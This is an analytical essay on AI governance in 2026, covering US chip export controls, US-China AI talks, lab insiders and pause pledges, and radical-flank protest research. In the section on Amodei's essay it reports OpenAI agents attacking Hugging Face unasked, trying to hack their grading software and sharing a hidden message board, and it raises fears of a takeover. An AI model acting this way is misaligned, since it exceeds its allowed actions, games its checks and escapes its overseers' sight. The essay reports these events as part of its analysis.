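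The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It is meant to stop Chinese companies renting chips they cannot buy. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of a chip's power. That is about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by splitting chips between them. Exporters also need licences for most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

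The timing looks like pressure, and The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes such steps before meeting Xi. The article also describes a domestic cause. Reporters had found that the Commerce Department was failing to stop the smuggling and overseas renting of chips, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over an affair with an executive at a Singapore cloud company. The Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's computing power while he led the American side of the AI dialogue.

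China's Commerce Ministry complained about the rule the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan, NDTV Profit reported.

Xi met Trump anyway and told him that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said on his return that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. That goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear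 weapons, but the written statements did not include it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. When asked what minimal safeguards might involve, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

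Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites people familiar with the discussions who said the incident channel was not working by mid-November. Senior officials were still relying on direct contacts. There appears to be no public account of the dialogue session promised for November.

Beijing then held back, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while American agencies with "different practices" decided what they wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further," according to The Straits Times.

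Within a week relations had worsened again. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. Beijing announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) links these controls to American restrictions on foreign-made robots in July. As of early December, the truce was due to expire on 10 January, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami before then.

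### What the two governments have agreed

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in charge of military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the size of training runs or the capabilities of models, or to set conditions for releasing them, and neither government has published a proposal that would do so. In an AFP report republished by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

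Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. If so, the lead strategy has helped diplomacy a little by making Washington, rather than Beijing, more willing to talk. But the same confidence makes a limit less attractive. Bessent praised the military understanding but said that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September, Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

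The Chinese government has been friendlier to talks about risk than to anything that might slow China down. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry described the November rule as an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. A state newspaper showed similar suspicion when it dismissed Amodei's call to slow down. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment".

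Xi, by contrast, raised safety risks with Trump himself three days after the rule came out. MacCarthy and Schonander predict that Beijing's attitude would change if the talks touched on competitiveness. China releases almost all its models openly, so anyone can download and modify them, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any American pressure against this as using safety to hold China back. A treaty to halt or pace development would require much more of China than limits on open release, and Xi's remarks about human control are poor evidence of how he would respond to one.

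### Why the sequence does not show cause

Setting each change in American controls beside the next step in the talks produces no clear pattern.

| Change in American controls | Next step in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip rules | November 2023: agreement to hold talks |
| December 2024: tighter chip rules | Talks restarted only in 2026 |
| December 2025 and January 2026: looser rules on the H200 | May 2026: agreement to a new dialogue |
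| June 2026: limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models, later partly lifted | September 2026: dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | Three days later: understanding on military decisions |

The talks made progress both after the US tightened chip controls and after it loosened them. The one long gap in talks followed a tightening, but it also coincided with a new president and a trade war. New chip restrictions therefore don't always end AI talks. We can't tell whether the talks would have gone better or worse without the controls, because the controls came before official talks began and there is no earlier period for comparison.

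Other things also changed each time. Mythos frightened both governments in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's agents frightened them again before the September summit. Xi wants calm relations with Washington ahead of a party congress in 2027, when he is likely to seek a fourth term, and China's control over minerals gave Trump a reason to be accommodating. Any of these could explain why the talks survived the November rule. Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought would reassure the Chinese that the president still believed in selling them technology. If Wilder is right, Beijing may have discounted the rule as the work of Trump's subordinates, in which case its restraint is weak evidence of how it would react to controls it thought he was committed to.

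The bigger difficulty is that neither side has yet asked for a promise that would require a large sacrifice. In the model of leverage and trust, controls affect whether China signs a deal because China would be worse off if the deal were broken. Exchanging testing methods carries little such risk, because each side can choose what to share and leave, however little they trust each other. The controls could therefore have ruined or improved the chances of a real treaty without visibly affecting the meetings so far.

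### Should negotiators link the two?

The writer Sebastian Mallaby would lift chip controls in exchange for a non-proliferation pact with China to keep dangerous AI from spreading. The Geneva talks give his proposal some support because, by Singer's account, Chinese officials came to ask for the controls to be lifted.

Singer himself argues that the United States should refuse any "chips for safety" deal, in which it eases controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. He calls a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks both countries now have reason to fear misuse of AI, so they can compare methods for testing models without trading concessions. He would still keep some things secret, such as the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data.

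MacCarthy and Schonander want even less from the talks. They argue that the two sides should exchange information without negotiating, with no treaty, no shared norms and no trade of chips for Chinese restraint. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is sensible, as with human control of nuclear weapons. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the talks have rebuilt some trust.

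Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom they quote, also wants to leave export controls out of the dialogue. He favours tightening the controls to keep the largest possible lead, and says this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety." But he hopes for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, America's. His plan is harder to carry out than theirs, because China would have to accept limits while the United States withholds the concession China most wants. China would sign only if it valued American restraint, or feared AI, enough to do without that concession.

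The events of November suggest that modest talks can proceed separately from chip controls, since Beijing objected to the rule in one forum and discussed AI risk in another. They offer little support for McGuire's argument, because nobody in Shenzhen proposed a constraint on development.

Mallaby's proposal also has a practical problem. In the Busan truce, Washington already promised some restraint on technology in return for Chinese minerals, and that restraint is part of what he wants to offer for an AI pact. If Washington relaxed the controls in exchange for the pact, Chinese negotiators could fairly ask whether they were making a second concession for something they had already been promised.

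The talks and the export controls would also become hard to keep separate if the talks turned to capabilities. A treaty that capped training runs would need inspectors to count chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore. The November rule already requires exporters to consider how much computing power a foreign data centre provides to Chinese customers. Diplomats can compare testing methods without discussing chips or data centres, but an inspection system like the one Alexander describes would cover the same ones as the export controls.

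## Does working inside frontier labs help or hinder a halt?

Inspectors could learn how much computing power a lab has by counting its chips, but the lab's own staff know best what it is training and how the models behave. Their help would make a halt easier to win and to enforce. Halt campaigners disagree about whether someone who takes a job at a lab can give that help or has joined the side the campaigners are trying to stop.

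### The alliance with the companies

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Alexander compared the AI field to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon handled capabilities, Greenpeace handled safety, and everyone went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked for DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. Safety people had also helped found and fund AI companies. By Alexander's account, most of a $580 million investment in Anthropic came from rationalists and effective altruists, members of two movements that worry a great deal about AI.

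Alexander's readers kept asking why people who feared extinction did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that a shaming campaign would do most harm to the companies that respond to shaming. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Stopping OpenAI might delay superintelligence by four years and let Mark Zuckerberg, who had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible, get there first. Alexander allowed that a thirty-year delay might let alignment research advance enough to change the answer.

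He also thought the alliance helped safety work. The companies funded safety teams, gave them the latest models, and listened to proposals for stopgap rules, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. AI researchers outside the companies were neutral or friendly towards safety, and a campaign against their field might make them as hostile to safety people as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

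The weak point in this argument is that the safety-minded companies were also racing each other. Alexander himself thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and others would struggle to catch up. Safety-minded people had founded both companies. If one of them slowed down, the obvious beneficiary was now the other rather than Facebook.

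### How insiders can get in the way

Safety work makes a model easier to sell, as Halberstadt acknowledged. A respected safety team also makes its employer more credible. A legislator who hears that the world's leading experts on AI risk work at the company may conclude that the problem is under control, or that it can't be as bad as campaigners claim, since the experts still work there. Buterin describes the opposite reaction, in which an outsider learns that lab staff sincerely believe AI might destroy the world, sees them building it at full speed, and wonders whether they belong to a death cult. Neither the legislator nor the outsider is likely to take an insider's warning at face value.

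Insiders may also keep quiet to protect their access. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe made this accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. While discussing a moratorium with investors, politicians and safety researchers, they kept meeting people who privately thought AI progress should stop. These people considered a stop infeasible, so they argued in public for something milder and avoided sounding extreme. Politicians then told Leahy and Gabe that most of the safety community disagreed with them. Leahy and Gabe called hiding such views lying for personal gain, and said that staff on safety teams did it to keep their ties with the labs.

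Several readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass. Another asked whether most people at the labs believed that progress should stop, and worried that campaigners would mistake real disagreement for dishonesty. An animal advocate thought working within a political system always requires some compromise.

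These replies answer the moral charge better than the practical one, because a campaigner loses an ally whether the ally is lying, compromising or unconvinced. The best evidence for concealment in the exchange concerns chief executives, not safety staff. One reader recalled that when a senator asked Sam Altman in May 2023 about his old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Altman talked about jobs. When pressed, he said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The same reader noted that Amodei had said on a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10% and 25%, but had left the figure out of his Senate testimony. Neither man denied the risk, but both said less about it to senators than they had elsewhere.

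Outsiders cannot easily tell whether people who join the labs change them or are changed by them. Adapting an old line about salaries, a reader of the essay suggested that it is hard to get someone to say something when their income or influence depends on not saying it. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange gave an example of an employee whose views had softened after joining.

Friendship may have some of the same effect without any dishonesty. Alexander suggested in 2022 that safety people might at least "glare a little" at a friend who took a job building more capable AI, and reported that most did not. The researcher Katja Grace describes a similar mood in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She writes that the sophisticated view among her acquaintances is to worry about regulating AI too much, and that some regard the public as a wild god that nobody should wake.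 She finds this baffling, and compares it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put you out in case you can never get warm again. Grace does not say how many of these people work at labs, so her account shows which opinions are respectable in her circle but not where they came from.

The alliance also led others to distrust safety advocates. In ChinaTalk's podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that left-wing critics of AI companies had long distrusted safety advocates too, seeing them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. That distrust had faded by September 2026, but for years it separated halt advocates from people who already disliked the industry.

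### What insiders can add

Ministers would find it harder to dismiss a warning about AI from someone inside a frontier lab than the same warning from a protester, because the insider can report what they have seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took his words as a sign of agreement at the top of the industry.

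People who leave a lab can be blunter than those who stay. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alberto credits his resignation with making safety concerns mainstream. Coxon did roughly what supporters of SURA recommend, and Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously get results. But Coxon could resign only because he had worked at Anthropic, so his case supports Halberstadt's advice to take the job as well as the campaigners' advice to quit.

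Insiders can also change a company's rules, and sometimes those of its rivals. Amodei gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit says that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this the "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad outcome for anyone who thinks, as he does, that the best current practices are still far from adequate.

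Finally, insiders can slow a lab directly. Irving argues that a company can pause alone more easily than it can join a coordinated pause, because it can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. That requires people who know them. He also expects that a promise to pause if other companies do would be harder to keep than it sounds, since each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. But insiders have only as much power as their employer allows. OpenAI fired three safety employees in early October, which Mowshowitz called unfortunate in *AI #189*.

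### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, was the best-known rule that safety-minded insiders had produced. It required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more dangerous, and the company pledged to pause development if those safeguards were not ready.

Leahy and Gabe disliked such policies from the start because politicians took them as proof that there was an acceptable way to keep going. They complained that Amodei was using his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The nonprofit ARC, which promoted the policies, described them as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. The promise to pause made this middle ground respectable, because a government had less reason to stop a company early if the company would stop itself when it reached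 real danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without that promise. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In the 2023 forum exchange, a reader worried that the $4 billion Amazon had promised Anthropic would tempt the company to declare its models less dangerous than they were. Anthropic instead changed the rule openly. That was more honest, but the result is much the same for a halt campaigner, because the pledge helped the case against a moratorium for more than two years before Anthropic dropped it.

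Anthropic had a reason, since a lab that stops while its rivals continue may only lose its influence over how they build AI, as Alexander argued in 2022. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The episode suggests that insiders can write a good rule and still be unable to keep it in force once it threatens the company's position. That weakens the argument that company policies make a halt unnecessary. It does not show that the work was useless, because Anthropic still publishes reports on the risks of its models that outsiders can use, although these reports do not stop training runs.

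### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Amodei also signed it.

The employees warned that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,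 and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request, reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI so that safety could catch up.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, who wants AI companies to stop, called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He said it had noticeably raised his hopes of survival, partly because so many employees had been willing to sign. By then it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

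The employees had chosen their request carefully. Both companies endorsed it, and neither had to delay anything to agree that governments should develop tools. Leahy and Gabe had wanted safety teams to say publicly that progress should stop. Three years later, more than a thousand lab employees said that it might have to slow. The letter doesn't show whether most of them were unwilling to go further or whether the signatories chose a milder text to get more names.

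Employees who would never sign a call for a moratorium may still have made one easier to enforce, because the tools for checking that a rival has slowed down are mostly the same as those for checking that it has stopped. The Institute for Progress, which built on the letter in a set of policy recommendations, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. MIRI wants governments to have similar tools ready for its Off Switch.

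### What Amodei asked for

Six weeks later, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. Amodei feared that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

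Amodei's essay describes a slowdown, which he calls pacing and says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators immediately. Amodei also wants labs to coordinate, and some of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

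He rejected earlier calls for a pause because, he says, there was little to do with the extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison and thinks an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the danger.

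This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for other uses of the time. Amodei also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI, and that time would have been useful in 2023 too. Governments could have used it to develop ways to verify an agreement, which they still lack. A halt campaigner might add that Amodei recommends slowing down only now that models are capable enough to be dangerous, and that labs like his made them so.

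### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei supports a slowdown only if democracies stay ahead of China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible". He supports restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protecting American models against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He mentioned a global pause but called an agreement on one "unlikely", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports.

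Qian asked people in Washington who shared this view how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. One way to widen the lead is to build better AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

In China, the essay's support for technological restrictions discredited its call for caution. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A plan from a lab with no stake in chip controls might have met the same suspicion, but Amodei made the charge easy to believe. An insider who wants a slowdown and also promotes the lead strategy may persuade American hawks but alienate China, whose agreement a global halt would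 need.

His November sequel is more explicit about a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Unlike the old scaling policy, this promise includes no test that outsiders could use to judge when Anthropic should stop. He proposes five-part legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says Washington should not loosen export controls while it talks to Beijing.

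According to Alberto, critics of the first essay ranged from those who saw a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation to those who thought that pacing was nowhere near enough and the technology had to stop. The media scholar Dave Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry could police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In his newsletter article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the flotation. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. Laws of the kind Amodei proposed in November could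 answer that objection, but none exists yet.

Halt campaigners were still unconvinced when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz announced a protest at the company for that day.

"Pacing" is also vague enough to attract people who want different things. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers it to a pause, after which he thinks the world would resume development from a worse position, but he complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. Insiders have begun to define it. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed in late November to measure pace by tracking how well its models predict text during training. Governments may need such a measure for any limit on AI, including a freeze, but if the companies choose it, they will also influence how tight the limit is.

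### Insiders, incidents and public pressure

It is hard to say how much of this insiders caused. The employees published their letter after news of the Hugging Face attack, and alarm grew in August as more came out. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the discovery that OpenAI had spent months training models that could all use what amounted to a shared message board. Coxon resigned in September, days before Amodei's essay appeared. Meanwhile, Sun says, the public had become furious about data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders had persuaded much of the left that the risks were real.

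Amodei says he changed his mind because of two things that AI systems did, and he credits neither his staff nor the campaigners. If he is right, a lab with no safety staff might also have been alarmed, although it might instead have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure. People with inside access helped to keep the attack from being seen that way. Amodei relies on an investigation by METR when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", a description that would have been hard to justify without inside access. Campaigners had spent years telling the public what such behaviour might lead to.

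The employees' letter is better evidence that insiders matter, because more than a thousand of them did something no campaign group could have done for them. But their employers were already under pressure when it came. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the day after the letter appeared that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The labs were also converging on the view that none of them could slow down alone. Anthropic had dropped its pledge for much the same reason.

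Anthropic did slow down a little in November, when it delayed its main training run by at least six weeks. By then, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's newest model had drawn level with Anthropic's on one leading index and was three points behind on another. Judging by released models, Anthropic had little lead to spare, and the policy it adopted in February would have excused it from pausing. People inside the company could evidently slow it without a rule requiring them to, but it is unknown whether they would accept a longer delay if OpenAI pulled ahead.

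## Do calls for a halt help or hurt moderate proposals?

In their letter, the lab employees asked for the means to slow AI down, while the protesters outside the labs want the companies to stop. Many people who work on AI policy ask for less than either, such as safety tests, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Some of them fear that protesters make everyone who worries about AI look unreasonable. Protesters often reply that demanding a halt makes a demand for audits look modest. Scholars of social movements have argued over this question since the 1970s, and psychologists have recently begun to test it in experiments.

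### How radicals can affect moderates

In 1975 Jo Freeman, who studied the women's movement, described its revolutionary groups as a "radical flank" that made other feminist organisations look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, after studying the funding of American civil rights groups between 1957 and 1970. He found that moderate groups such as the NAACP received more outside money as militant black activists became prominent, contrary to the usual view that the militants had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement. Two organisations, including Martin Luther King's, refused to open their full accounts, so Haines had to estimate or leave out nearly half of the income figures, though his records for the moderates were good.

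A movement's radicals can raise or lower support for its moderates, which is called a positive or negative radical flank effect. Psychologists explain the positive effect as a contrast effect, in which people find a moderate group more reasonable after hearing about an extreme one. In the negative effect, people judge the moderates guilty by association.

Radicals can also help moderates without changing anyone's opinion of the moderates. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office supplies chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples went to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. Similarly, an AI company that wanted protesters to go away might turn to outside evaluators.

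A group can be radical in what it demands or in how it behaves. PauseAI makes a radical demand, a treaty to stop the training of the most capable AI systems, but it organises peaceful marches and says it will publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Other opponents of AI are more disruptive. Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The distinction between demands and behaviour matters because almost all the experiments test radical behaviour, while most halt campaigners are radical only in what they demand.

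### What the experiments found

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, about 1,100 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics. It wanted either to improve factory farms or to end the eating of animals, and it either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second, moderate group. People who had read about the radical tactics gave the moderate group an average support score of 5.25, compared with 5.01 among those who had read about the peaceful ones.

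The effect was small. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was about 0.14 in this experiment and about the same in the second, which used climate groups. If one picked a person at random from each side of the experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which, as the researchers acknowledge, probably makes a contrast effect more likely than in ordinary life.

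Radical demands had much less effect than radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the tactics produced the effect. In the animal rights experiment, a demand to end all meat eating made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group but had no overall effect on support for it. The combination that most resembles PauseAI is a radical demand with peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was 5.12 when the other group used that combination and 4.90 when its demands and tactics were both moderate, a gap that could easily be chance.

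The radical demand did hurt the group that made it, whose support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to abolish meat, twice the drop that radical tactics caused. If AI is similar, a campaign for a halt makes the campaigners somewhat less popular and does little to help or hurt the moderates. That would disappoint campaigners who hope their demand will make audits look modest, but it should reassure moderates who fear guilt by association.

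*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect in Britain. The study randomly assigned 485 people to read one of three fictional newspaper articles about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food. Two protest groups appeared in each article. Both were peaceful in the first, both were violent in the second, and one of each appeared in the third. The violent groups harassed people who ate meat or would not sign a petition. The study measured support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts, on a scale from 1 to 7. The peaceful group scored 4.12 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful (d = 0.50).

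The same researchers ran a similar study with 455 Americans, about a campaign to ban fracking in a county in Utah. The moderates' gain was much smaller (d = 0.16) and not statistically significant. The gain was significant among people who already sympathised with environmental causes, and there was none among the less sympathetic. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, so this is at most weak evidence that the effect depends on prior sympathy.

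Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (d = 0.03). Kane chose a sample just large enough to detect an effect of 0.50. If the true effect is 0.14, as in the two larger experiments, a study would need about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting it. His result is therefore hard to reconcile with the British one but is consistent with a small effect or none. The study is also self-published, and its participants were less conservative than the British ones.

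These studies used invented groups, but Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, studied a real one. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its gantries. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of the British public for Social Change Lab just before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

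The second finding is the evidence for a radical flank effect, but the effect is smaller than the first finding suggests. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 of a point more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by only about 0.2 of a point. The protests would therefore account for roughly 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. Social Change Lab attributes a rise in support for climate policies mostly to the conference, but argues that the conference cannot explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, because people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more supportive of climate policies. This argument is reasonable, though people who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about environmental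 groups and issues in general.

| Study | People | Moderates' gain when another group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | about 1,100 | d = 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | about 1,650 | d = 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 485 | d = 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 455 | d = 0.16, not significant |
| Kane, repeat of the British study | 127 | d = 0.03, not significant |
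| Social Change Lab, Just Stop Oil | 1,415 | small, with no comparison group |

More goodwill for moderate groups did not increase support for policy. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could be due to chance. There were also signs that opinion polarised, as people who already disliked Friends of the Earth turned further against climate policies and its supporters became keener on them. For AI, the lack of added policy support is the more worrying result, because a think tank that wants mandatory audits gains little if the public likes it more but does not want audits any more than before.

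Extreme protest usually hurts the people who do it. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes Australian research which found that extreme climate protests risked turning people against the groups responsible but could still increase concern about climate change.

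### How far this applies to AI

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI protests, or surveyed the same people before and after one. Polling suggests that most Americans do not find a pause radical. YouGov asked American adults about a pause in the week after an open letter called for one in 2023, and between 58% and 61% were in favour, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question and got 51%. It is easy to agree with a pollster, and few respondents will have considered what a pause would involve. But if most people already like the idea of a pause, hearing about it is unlikely to make audits look mild by comparison.

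Legislators and lab executives probably find a halt much more extreme than voters do, so the contrast might make moderate proposals look more reasonable to them. The experiments didn't include legislators or executives. An official who meets both campaigners and policy analysts also knows more about them than someone who has read two paragraphs in an online survey.

A contrast effect only occurs if people can tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab suspects that it works best in large movements, where the moderates are easy to identify. AI safety is small, and its groups are easy to confuse. PauseAI and PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, are separate organisations with different leaders, and PauseAI admits that this confuses people. When PauseAI appealed for money in 2026, one reader of a specialist forum insisted that nobody could evaluate it without considering what the American group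 had done. If a reader that familiar with the field judges the two together, a congressional aide may well put both in the same category as a think tank that wants audits.

Opponents of regulation have good reason to encourage people to confuse moderate proposals with calls for a halt. Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents can link its moderates to its radicals, which may cancel or reverse any benefit the radicals bring to the moderates. Nobody was trying to do this in their experiments, but in Washington, companies and politicians who want no rules can describe an audit requirement as the first step towards shutting AI down.

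The group that looks moderate by comparison may also be an AI company. Protesters outside Anthropic's office make Amodei's speed limits and outside evaluators look like a sensible compromise, but advocates of strict regulation would consider them a minimum. In climate politics the moderates were rarely oil company employees, though ExxonMobil's denial of climate change made it easier for BP to look responsible when it acknowledged the problem in 1997.

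Moderates have the most to lose from violence. Most of the evidence comes from elections and opinion polls, and the studies that Dasch and colleagues summarise have mixed results. One found that violent protests against racism in the United States moved white voters towards the Republicans, and another that Green parties lost votes near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage. But after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives were more likely to support the protesters' main policy goals if they lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent protests. PauseAI thinks being associated with violence could be catastrophic unless it acts quickly, and it refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence.

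### Giving politicians a reason to act

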